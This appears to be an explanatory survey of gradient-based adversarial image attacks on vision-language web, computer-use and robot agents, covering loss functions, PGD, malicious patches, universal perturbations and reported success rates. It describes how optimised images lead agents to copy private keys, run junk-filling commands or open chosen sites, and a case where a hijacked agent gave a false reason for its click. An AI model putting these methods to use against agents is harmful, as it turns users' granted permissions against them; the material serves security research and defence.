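# Gradient-based attacks on vision-language agents and why they are hard to defend against

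## What is a gradient-based attack, and what is a multimodal agent?

A multimodal agent is a program that takes in images and text and acts in response, for example by clicking on a web page, typing into a terminal or moving a robot arm. At its centre is a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. A gradient-based attack alters an input to such a network so that the output changes in a way the attacker has chosen. The attacker calculates how to change each pixel of an image to push the output towards the goal, then shifts the pixels accordingly. The altered image often looks the same to a person.

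Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, where a successful attack produced a wrong label. An attack on an agent can make it buy something, delete a file or move incorrectly, using whatever permissions its user has granted.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to order an office chair from a web shop. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into four stages. First, the agent takes a screenshot and lists the elements it could click, each with a label such as a number. Second, the VLM receives the user's request, the screenshot and the list, and writes a reply that recommends an action, often with a short explanation. Third, ordinary program code discards any explanation and keeps only the command, such as a click on element 21. Fourth, the browser carries out the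 click, the page changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the same loop for a computer-use agent, meaning a VLM that reads screenshots and operates a browser or a whole computer, as three equations:

$$y_t = M(I_t, b, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, which turns the screenshot $I_t$, the user's task $b$ and the history $h_t$ into text $y_t$. The parser $P$ turns that text into an action $a_t$, and $T$ describes how the action changes the state $E_t$ of the computer. An attacker who plants an image on a web page can directly change only $I_t$, but wants the computer to reach a particular state $E$.

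A robot runs the same loop with camera frames in place of screenshots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives a frame and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and its output sets the next small movement of the arm and gripper. The camera then takes another frame and the cycle repeats, usually several times a second. Each movement changes the next frame, so one wrong movement can make later ones wrong too. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for controllers that learn to predict how a scene will develop, illustrates this with a robot arm whose whole path changes after a small change to the camera image alters the controller's action.

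### Inside a vision-language model

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts of most open VLMs. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A projector converts those features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's text as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In LLaVA, an open VLM used in many early attacks, the encoder comes from CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, and the projector is a single linear layer.

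This design computes the probability of every possible next token from the pixels through an unbroken series of arithmetic steps, so anyone who has the weights can work out how each pixel affects each probability. Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete, and small steps along a gradient do not lead from one token to another. Against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output, the two text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried produced the chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials. Their image attack produced it in 100% of trials on every VLM they tested.

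The failure of the text attacks did not show that the language models were robust, though, because the attacks were weak. The same team built test cases for GPT-2, an older language model, in which a successful text was certain to exist. When the better attack could change only as many tokens as the known solution did, it found a solution in about 11% of the cases.

### Gradient, loss and budget

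A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from some reference output. During training, developers adjust the model's weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. If $x$ is the image, $c$ the text that accompanies it and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ the text the attacker wants the model to write, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

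where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the wanted text a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number for each input value, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that training itself relies on, computes all of these numbers together.

Without a limit on how much the image can change, an attacker could replace it entirely. Studies therefore set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ on the change $\delta$, most often by requiring $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 16/255 lets each colour value of every pixel rise or fall by up to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. For example, a value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136.

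Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed spending the whole budget in one step. Their fast gradient sign method adds $\epsilon$ to each value where the gradient is positive and subtracts it where the gradient is negative. The size of the gradient drops out because every pixel has its own allowance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness:

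$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed one. When $y$ is the correct answer, the update raises the loss, making the model less likely to give that answer. To get a particular output, an attacker sets $y$ to that output and subtracts the step instead of adding it. When an attack is confined to one region of the screen, as in *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the projection also cancels every change outside the region and rounds the rest to whole brightness levels.

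PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible image, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height. They concluded that other methods that use only gradients would rarely do much better. They based this conclusion on experiments with small image classifiers and did not prove it.

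### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. Image models commonly take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of only 0.001 and a budget of 16/255,

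$$\frac{16}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 9.4$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds for some answer, a shift of 9.4 can raise that answer's probability from about 1% to about 99%, even though each pixel contributes very little to the shift.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the example have size 0.001 and each input moves by 16/255 up or down at random, the typical shift is about 0.024, nearly 400 times smaller than when every change pushes the same way. Real networks show the same contrast. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that a classifier still got 51% right on images of handwritten digits covered in noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Optimised changes with about a sixteenth of that strength reduced its accuracy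 to zero.

Deep networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the linear account assumes that the original and altered images lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found many boundaries between pieces on the path from one image to the other, more than in random directions. The sum above therefore shows why having many inputs helps the attacker, but it cannot predict how far a given VLM's output will move. The gradient can change across these boundaries, which is one reason to recompute it at each step, as PGD does.

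### What the attacker knows and controls

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights. If the model is open, the attacker can download it, optimise the image on their own computer, and publish the image where an agent will come across it. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of web agents, justifies assuming this access on the ground that many people run agents on open models to avoid paying for commercial ones. Access to part of the model may be enough. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes access only to the vision encoder.

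When the victim model's weights are secret, the attacker can optimise the image on open models, called surrogates, and hope that it also works on the victim. This is called a transfer attack. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used four CLIP encoders as surrogates for commercial models. An attacker without the weights or a good surrogate can still send the victim many slightly different images and infer from its answers which changes help. Security researchers call both situations "black-box", and use "grey-box" when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

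*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes black-box access as the most realistic case for commercial products, and much of the research assumes it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts 36 works that assume black-box access, 16 that assume white-box, 4 that assume grey-box and 9 that mix them. Because the survey includes attacks that use composed prompts as well as optimised images, these figures do not show how often gradient attacks work without the weights.

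An attacker's control over the image matters as much as their knowledge of the model. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) systematically varied how much control the attacker had over the image in attacks on LLaVA. They counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the attacker's sentence exactly.

| What the attacker could change | Limit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, slightly | ε = 2/255 | 0% |
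| Every pixel, slightly | ε = 4/255 | 94% |
| A patch in a fixed place | 60 × 60 pixels, 7% of the image | 95% |
| A patch in a random place | 120 × 120 pixels | 0% |
| A patch in a random place | 160 × 160 pixels, 51% of the image | 98% |

An adversarial patch is an optimised region that fills only a small part of the view. It may be quite small if the attacker knows where it will appear, but the attack is much harder if they don't. Using a physical object, such as a printed sticker, is harder still because distance, angle and lighting change how it looks to the camera. Attackers compensate by optimising over many simulated views at once. They can also optimise over many user requests or screens, and a perturbation that works across such a collection is called a universal perturbation.

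### Written instructions and planted backdoors

Two other attacks on agents resemble this one but need different defenses. In prompt injection, the attacker writes an instruction in ordinary language where the agent will read it, such as in a product description, in an image or on a real object. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies attackers who put legible text on posters and signs and know little more about the victim than the model's name. This kind of attack needs no gradient, and a person who looks at the sign can read the text.

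The distinction between gradient-based attacks and prompt injection is not always clear. *MIRAGE* calls its method "visual prompt injection", although the attacker optimises pixels and writes no instruction. When Bailey and colleagues let the patch move around the picture, the optimisation began to produce recognisable objects and text.

An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, by tampering with the data or the weights so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. *AgentRAE*, which *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites, is about backdoors that on-screen notifications trigger in phone agents. A gradient-based attack leaves the model unchanged and exploits weaknesses that normal training produced. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies adversarial images as attacks by an outsider and as "one-shot",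 with no lasting foothold in the system. Replacing a corrupted model with a clean copy removes a backdoor but does not stop an adversarial image.

### From misread digits to steered models

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and always found one that was hard to see. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". More surprisingly, changes computed for one network often fooled others. Among their digit classifiers, 2% to 87% of the changes carried over, depending on the pair of networks.

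The fast gradient sign method made such examples quick to produce a year later. Mądry and colleagues reported that it cut an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, though with a large budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also framed attack and defence as a single problem, in which the attacker looks for the worst allowed change and the developer looks for weights that keep even that change harmless.

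Also in 2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, by Huang, Papernot and colleagues, extended the attack from networks that assign labels to networks that choose actions. The networks played four Atari games from the screen image, and the attack altered each frame before the network received it. In many cases, changes within a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, though changes that small would be lost in conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. Attacks computed on a separately trained network did less damage but still worked in most games. Under a different kind of budget, which permits large changes to a few pixels, the best attack on Pong drew a false ball below the real one.

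VLMs connected the two lines of research in 2023, since they output text and text can contain commands. Carlini and colleagues made VLMs write abuse that the models' training was supposed to prevent. Bailey and colleagues optimised images that made LLaVA copy the user's private message into a command to send an email. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, this worked for 90% of requests the attack had not seen during optimisation. LLaVA was not connected to an email program, so the experiment tested only whether it wrote the command.

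### What changes when the victim is an agent

An attack on a real agent is more constrained than these early experiments, and it can do more harm. The attacker controls only part of the input. In Wu and colleagues' web-shop experiments, the attacker was a seller who could alter one product photo, which made up less than 5% of the page's pixels. Han and colleagues point out that the rest of the page also keeps changing. The photo may load in another position, next to other products and under another number, so an image that makes the model answer "21" no longer helps the attacker once 21 refers to a competitor's product.

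The effect must also survive several processing steps. Software resizes the screenshot, the model writes its reply, and a parser accepts or rejects that reply. The parser is not differentiable, meaning that no gradient passes through it, so attackers optimise for text they expect it to accept. Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded at successive stages, using patches optimised on the victim models themselves. The model wrote the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, the parser recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. An attack success rate, the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage the study measured.

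Finally, the agent's output is an action, and outputs that are similar as text can have very different effects. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, study models that write the position of a click as a string of digits. An error in the last digit may leave the click on the same button, while an error in the hundreds digit moves it across the screen, but the usual loss treats both errors the same. They got the best results at redirecting a click to a chosen spot when they weighted the digits by place value. Attacks on robots also target movement. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) lists earlier objectives that push the arm as far as possible from its correct action, disturb its direction or force it along a particular path.

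An agent's action also isn't undone when the image leaves the screen. In some of the successful runs Liu and colleagues recorded, the agent ran the attacker's terminal command and then returned to the user's original task, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would have had no reason to look further.

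## How can an image on a screen make an agent take a chosen action?

The attacker wants to cause a result on the victim's computer, such as a purchase or a copied file, but cannot compute a useful gradient from that result back to the pixels. Several of the steps in between are ordinary program code or choices between discrete options, and a slight change to a pixel usually leaves their output unchanged. Attackers therefore optimise something earlier in the chain that changes smoothly, most often the probability that the model writes a particular text. The attack then works only as well as this substitute predicts the real result.

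### A target text in place of a result

Liu and colleagues write out both goals for their attack on computer-use agents. Ideally, the attacker would look for the patch $\delta$ that maximises

$$\Pr\left[G_{\text{adv}}(E_T) = 1 \mid b, I, \delta\right]$$

where $b$ is the user's task, $I$ the screenshot and $E_T$ the final state of the computer. $G_{\text{adv}}$ is a test that returns 1 if the attacker's goal holds in that state, for example if a copy of the user's private key now lies in a certain folder. Since nobody can compute a gradient for this quantity, they solve a different problem:

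$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{i,m}\, L\big(m(i \oplus_{\Omega} \delta),\, s^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $i \oplus_\Omega \delta$ is a screenshot with the patch in a fixed region $\Omega$, $m$ is a model, $s^*$ is a text that contains the attacker's command, and $L$ is the usual loss for a target text. The formula does not include the computer's final state.

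The gradient can break at six points between the web page and the command, and attackers have a way around each of them.

| Step | Why the gradient stops | What attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| The computer displays the page | Colour conversion depends on the monitor | Train a small network to imitate the conversion |
| A parser lists the clickable elements | Its output is a set of boxes and labels | Require that this output stay the same |
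| Software resizes the screenshot | Image libraries do not track gradients | Use a differentiable version of resizing |
| The file stores whole brightness levels | Rounding moves in jumps | Round after each step, or ignore rounding when computing the gradient |
| The model picks each token | It picks one and drops the rest | Optimise the probabilities |
| Program code extracts the command | It matches patterns in text | Aim for text that fits the pattern |

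How attackers handle token choice affects all the results below. In normal use, a model picks one token, adds it to the text and then computes probabilities for the next. During optimisation, the attacker uses teacher forcing, which means giving the model the target text as if it had already written it and reading off the probability of each token given the correct ones before it. These probabilities all vary smoothly with the pixels. However, the probability of the tenth token assumes that the first nine are correct. If the running agent picks a different first token, it continues from text the attacker didn't optimise for.

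Long targets are fragile because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. Aichberger and colleagues optimised until every token of their target had a probability above 99%. If all 52 tokens of their longer target had a probability of exactly 99%, a model that samples from its unmodified probabilities (a sampling temperature of 1) would write the whole text only about 59% of the time ($0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$). A model that always takes the most probable token (a temperature of 0) would write it every time.

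An attacker can also shorten the target. Han and colleagues traced how each agent's code processes the model's reply and kept only the tokens that determine the browser command, leaving out the explanation that the code discards. The average target fell from 88 tokens to 9.5, and the average success rate, judged by the click the browser carried out, rose from 70.4% to 91.9%.

Attackers can also combine the text loss with other losses. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) attacked shopping agents whose users had asked for the cheapest item. They altered the photo of an expensive product so that the agent would write that product's screen coordinates. The text loss alone worked in 45% of cases, and they attribute the failures to the agent's ability to read the price next to the photo. They then added a loss that moved the photo's features towards the average features of 500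 cheap products. This loss worked in 39% of cases by itself and in 82% when combined with the text loss. They tested on single screenshots with one cheap and one expensive item, and the attacker knew where on the screen the target would appear.

### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues worked out the constraints on a patch most fully. They attacked an agent in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks on a Windows computer. The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open VLM, in its version with 11 billion parameters, and controlled the mouse and keyboard by writing short programs. Before the model saw a screenshot, a screen parser drew numbered boxes around the elements it had found and described them in text. Slightly simplified, the attacker's problem is

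$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta_{\mathcal{R}}^{\epsilon}} L\Big(f_\theta\big(p,\ q(l(s, s_{\text{box}}) + \delta)\big),\ y\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad g(s + \delta) = g(s) \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{box}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{R}} = 0$$

The screenshot is $s$, the parser is $g$, and $l$ draws the parser's boxes $s_{\text{box}}$ onto the screenshot. The function $q$ resizes the result for the model $f_\theta$, which also receives the text $p$. The attacker wants the model to output the target $y$. The set $\Delta_{\mathcal{R}}^{\epsilon}$ contains the allowed perturbations, which are zero outside the patch region $\mathcal{R}$, change brightness only in whole levels and stay within the budget.

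The two conditions in the second line deal with the parser. The attacker can alter only the original screenshot, but the model sees the version with the parser's boxes drawn on it. Aichberger and colleagues therefore ran the parser once, optimised the patch on the annotated image, and required that the parser produce the same boxes and descriptions for the altered screen as for the clean one. They also chose a region that no box crossed, because a box drawn over the patch would cover some of its pixels. During optimisation they checked regularly for new boxes inside the patch, planning to return to an earlier version if one appeared, but none did.

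The patch filled about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of a desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. One target output was a 33-token program that opened a terminal and filled the computer's memory with junk. The other was a 52-token program that opened a pornographic website. Both programs contained every command needed for the attack. Steering the agent towards a bad goal and letting it write the commands itself was less reliable, because agents that accepted the goal often failed to write a working program.

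Aichberger and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the model's output matched the target exactly. A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair, even though the model's input also included 4,000 to 5,200 tokens of instructions and screen descriptions. The patch never worked on a different screenshot, but when the user made a different request on the same screen, it worked in 31% to 66% of trials at temperature 1, depending on the setting and the target.

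### Aiming a click

Ran and Zhao attacked models that write a click's position as digits. They designed one objective to make the click miss (an untargeted attack) and another to make it hit an element the attacker chose (a targeted attack).

For the attacker who wants a miss, they turn the digits into a position that varies smoothly with the pixels. Let $p_{k,j}(v)$ be the probability of digit $v$ at place $j$ of coordinate $k$, and let $a_{k,j}$ be the value of that place, which is 100, 10 or 1 for a three-digit number. The expected digit and the "soft coordinate" are

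$$\tilde d_{k,j} = \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\, p_{k,j}(v), \qquad \tilde c_k = \sum_j a_{k,j}\, \tilde d_{k,j}$$

The attack then maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the centre of the correct element. This favours changes that move the click furthest from the element, whereas an ordinary text loss would only make the correct digits less likely.

It seems natural to reverse this for a targeted attack and pull the soft click towards the chosen element. Ran and Zhao show with an example why that fails. Suppose the target's hundreds digit is 5, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.48, 8 a probability of 0.16 and 9 a probability of 0.36. The expected digit is

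$$1(0.48) + 8(0.16) + 9(0.36) = 5$$

so the soft coordinate is exactly where the attacker wants it. But the most probable digit is 1, and the model will write 1. On the scale of 0 to 1,000 that these models use, the click lands 400 units from the target. The average of several digits can match a digit that the model would never choose.

Their targeted attack therefore raises the probability of each target digit $d^{\text{tgt}}_{k,j}$ directly and weights the digits by place value:

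$$L_T = -\frac{\sum_{k,j} a_{k,j} \log p_{k,j}\big(d^{\text{tgt}}_{k,j}\big)}{\sum_{k,j} a_{k,j}}$$

For a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit receives about 90% of the weight and the last digit less than 1%.

Ran and Zhao tested attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on OS-Atlas and UGround, two open models that locate elements on a screen. They used only tasks that the model got right on the clean screenshot. An untargeted attack succeeded if the click landed outside the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeded if it landed inside another element they had picked at random.

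| Objective | Miss, OS-Atlas | Miss, UGround | Hit target, OS-Atlas | Hit target, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text loss | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Soft-coordinate distance | **75.07%** | **72.93%** | 15.73% | 27.59% |
| Digit loss, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Digit loss, place weights | 62.65% | 53.87% | **44.86%** | **62.67%** |

The budget, the models and the number of steps were the same in every row, so the differences come from the objective. Testing only the ordinary text loss would have put targeted success on UGround at 16%, when an attacker could reach 63%. Unreadable answers counted as misses, which could have inflated the untargeted results, but every answer in the best untargeted attack contained valid coordinates. On a smaller set of tasks, the same attack made both models miss in more than half of the cases even with a budget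 of 4/255.

These figures are weaker evidence of the danger to a running agent. The attacker needs the model's weights, alters the whole screenshot, and computes a new perturbation for each screenshot and instruction. A seller who controls one product photo can do none of this on a stranger's computer. Ran and Zhao also used saved screenshots, so clicks had no consequences. The attack succeeded far less often when they compressed or blurred the altered image.

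### One image for many requests and screens

A real attacker publishes an image once and does not know who will see it, which calls for a universal perturbation. The usual way to make one is to add up the loss over many examples. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection*, minimise

$$\sum_{p,\,d,\,H} L\Big(f\big(p,\ r(M_d(I_d + \delta)),\ H\big),\ a^{*}\Big)$$

where $p$ runs over likely user requests, $d$ over monitors and $H$ over invented action histories. The model is $f$, $L$ is again the text loss, the attacker's chosen action is $a^*$, $I_d$ is the page as the browser draws it for monitor $d$, $M_d$ is that monitor's colour conversion and $r$ is resizing. The sum forces a single $\delta$ to work reasonably well in every combination.

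Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the web page or has broken into it, and can alter any part of it that all the monitors display. Screenshots record the colours after conversion for the particular monitor, and the attack failed completely when the researchers ignored this conversion. They then trained a network for each type of monitor to imitate its conversion, using pages with random changes as examples, and computed gradients through that network. Against Gemma-3, an open VLM, their success rate was 91 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack in their comparison.

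Attackers can add random noise to a screenshot during optimisation to simulate small differences between screenshots. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a banner at the top of a medical website that was optimised over noisy copies of one screenshot, with extra noise around the clock because the time would differ in later screenshots. The banner targeted UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate computers. The user wanted a database of natural products, but the model clicked on a prescription drug the attacker had chosen. It wrote that the drug was listed as a natural product, so its stated reason seemed to fit the request.

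Aichberger and colleagues trained their patches on all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, and tested them on 12 other requests and 12 other screenshots. They also replaced the screen parser with one that the patches had not met during training. These are the success rates on unseen requests and screens at temperature 1:

| Setting and target | Same parser | Unseen parser |
|---|---|---|
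| Desktop, fill the memory | 89% | 36% |
| Desktop, open the website | 90% | 24% |
| Social media, fill the memory | 75% | 29% |
| Social media, open the website | 84% | 71% |

At temperature 0, the patches worked every time with the parser used in training and 40% to 98% of the time with the other parser. A patch for a single desktop screen took at most 600 optimisation steps, while one for many desktop screens took about 20,000. A patch trained on three Llama models together worked on all three in at least 92% of trials at temperature 1, but it failed on a fourth model not used in training.

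The patches also had some effect in the middle of a task. Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, let it open the browser and find the site by itself, and then placed the patch on the page. On unseen screens, the memory attack succeeded in 45% of trials at temperature 1 and the website attack in 38%, well below the 75% and 84% in the table. By then the model's input also contained a record of its earlier actions, which was absent from the inputs used to train the patches.

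However, "unseen screens" had a narrow meaning in these tests. The patch always stayed in the same place. The desktop icons moved but never covered it, and the other social media posts changed but the attacker's post always came first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, also let the patch's position change. They built imitations of six websites, including Amazon and the video site Bilibili, and filled them with real content in random arrangements. An attack succeeded if the model wrote the exact command to open the attacker's web address. Patches made with Aichberger and colleagues' method, using 12 hand-made screenshots each, succeeded in only 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the model.

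Zhang and colleagues then trained patches on a large supply of these imitation pages and added a second loss to draw the model's attention to the patch. This loss is the model's average attention to the rest of the screen divided by its average attention to the patch. Success rose to between 17% and 50%, with a fairly large budget of 32/255. Most of the gain came from the imitation pages. On OS-Atlas, success fell from 32.6% to 16.7% when they replaced those pages with 100 screenshots collected by hand, but only to 28.0% when they dropped the attention loss. However, the test pages came from the same generator as the training pages, which favours their method over the older ones, and success on real pages could be lower.

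Moving the attacker's item can change its label, which also changes the correct target text. At each optimisation step, Han and colleagues rebuilt the page with the attacker's picture in a new place among different neighbouring items, worked out its new label, and used that label in the target. When they adapted Zhang and colleagues' attack to the same task but kept its target label fixed, it succeeded in 17% to 18% of cases.

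Han and colleagues' average success rate of 91.9% comes from tests with new user requests but page arrangements that they had used during optimisation. On new arrangements, success fell by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of website. In a harder test with four suitable products on a page, they moved the attacker's picture and replaced its neighbours, and success averaged 80.0%. One agent clicked on the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the difference came from pop-ups, login requests and pages that failed to load.

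Besides better training, a difference in goals probably explains some of the gap between this result and the 17% to 50% that Zhang and colleagues reported. In Han and colleagues' tests, the attacker's product was one of several that suited the user's request, so the image only had to sway the agent's choice among them. Zhang and colleagues needed the agent to abandon its task and open an unrelated address. Making an agent do something it might have done anyway is probably easier, and such an attack would also be harder for the user to notice.

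### From text to effect

Aichberger and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both counted exact text matches, which do not show whether anything happened on the computer. Liu and colleagues tested this. They combined 15 attack goals with two web pages and four harmless user tasks to make 120 cases, and ran each on five open models, for a total of 600 runs. The goals included copying a private key, adding a line to a configuration file and stopping a VPN service. The patches used against each model were optimised on that same model and placed at a fixed position on a page that the agent visited during its task.

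| Model | Wrote the target text | Produced a valid action | Had the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The fall from 84.5% to 47.0% has two causes, and the figures do not show how much each contributed. First, the action parser rejects text in the wrong form. Aguvis often wrapped the command in an explanation or left it incomplete, and EvoCUA kept describing the page without acting. Second, the test moved from saved images to live pages. Liu and colleagues measured the target text offline, but in the live test the browser rendered, cropped and compressed the patch before it reached the model. In some failed cases, the model had written the full command offline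 but produced only a stray click when the agent was running.

The further fall to 20.3% happened after the agent accepted the action. A terminal command has no effect if the agent types it into the wrong window, enters only part of it, carries out the steps in the wrong order or lacks permission. This loss varied greatly between models. With Qwen3.5-4B, 67 of 80 valid actions had the intended effect, but only 8 of 60 did with EvoCUA.

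A single success rate can be misleading. Attacks on UI-TARS succeeded 100% of the time when judged by the text the model wrote, the highest rate of the five models, but 0% of the time when judged by what happened to the computer, the lowest rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong clicks, repeated actions and drifting away from the task, so the model was clumsy rather than resistant to the attack. If that is right, a more capable successor with the same weakness to images could be more dangerous, because it would carry out the attacker's commands correctly.

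The 20.3% average could also be too high or too low for other situations. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which is also the first step of every attack, so an agent might be harder to divert from a task that needs no terminal. On the other hand, the attack optimised only the text, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who also accounts for the agent's code could succeed more often.

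The patches depended heavily on their position. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues left one patch where it had been during training, and the model wrote the target text in 11 of 12 trials. When they moved the patch to eight nearby positions, with 12 trials at each, it failed in all 96. They had trained it for one position only, and Han and colleagues' moving pictures show that not every patch has to stay in place. Still, a test with a fixed patch can greatly overstate the danger on a page whose layout changes.

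### Are some models harder to attack?

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, reported that attacks on shopping agents succeeded far more often against LLaVA-1.5 than against Qwen2.5-VL, both open models. The agents bought products in a purpose-built web shop where one photo carried a perturbation of up to 16/255. With PGD, the attack success rate was 53.8% against LLaVA-1.5 and 7.7% against Qwen2.5-VL, across 630 trials per model. With a variant of PGD that starts from the unaltered image, the rates were 52.6% and 6.5%.

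The paper defines success as the agent buying the attacker's product, but its published success rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents would have made anyway. Without an attack, LLaVA bought the wrong product or none in 9.8% of trials and Qwen in 1.7%. The gap between the models is still large if we count only the drop in correct purchases under PGD, which was 44.0 percentage points for LLaVA and 6.0 for Qwen.

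More seriously, PGD was probably not the strongest attack available. Paredes La Torre also tried a method that optimised the photo on four CLIP encoders, without access to either model's weights. It did better than PGD on both models, with 66.9% against LLaVA and 15.5% against Qwen. An attacker with the weights could use the same photo, so the strongest white-box attack must be at least as successful. The PGD results therefore do not show how much Qwen2.5-VL can withstand.

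Other studies that attacked both families give conflicting answers.

| Study | What counted as success | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paredes La Torre, PGD | Any result except the correct purchase | 53.8% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 7.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exact command to open the attacker's address | 50.1% (LLaVA-1.5-13B) | 16.6% (Qwen2-VL-7B) |
| Qian and Kang | Choice of the expensive product | 79% (LLaVA-1.6-7B) | 82% (Qwen-VL) |
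| Han and colleagues | Browser click on the attacker's item | 88.4% (LLaVA-1.5-13B) | 92.5% (Qwen2-VL-7B) |

Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B and found LLaVA three times as easy to hijack. Han and colleagues attacked the same two models and found Qwen slightly easier. A model may therefore look robust only because the attack suited it badly, and a better choice of objective can remove its advantage. None of the other three studies attacked Qwen2.5-VL, so that version may really be harder to fool. But the Qwen family as a whole is not harder to fool, since Qwen3.5-4B suffered the most real damage in Liu and colleagues' tests.

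## What happens when an agent has several parts, or meets other agents?

Many agents contain more than one model. A second model may describe images or check the first model's work, and some agents also send each other messages and pictures. An extra part can stop an attack, but it gives the attacker another target if it processes anything from a web page. Wu and colleagues measured both effects in web agents.

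### One altered image in a web shop

VWA-Adv is a set of 200 adversarial tasks built on VisualWebArena, a group of self-hosted websites (a classifieds site, a forum and a shop) on which web agents carry out tasks. Each adversarial task starts from a task that an agent could complete without interference, and pairs an image or text the agent saw along the way with a goal for the attacker. Some goals are to deceive the agent about a fact, such as an item's price or colour. Others are to make it do something, such as put the item in the cart or post a comment. A script checks the final state of the website or the agent's answer to the user to determine whether the attack succeeded.

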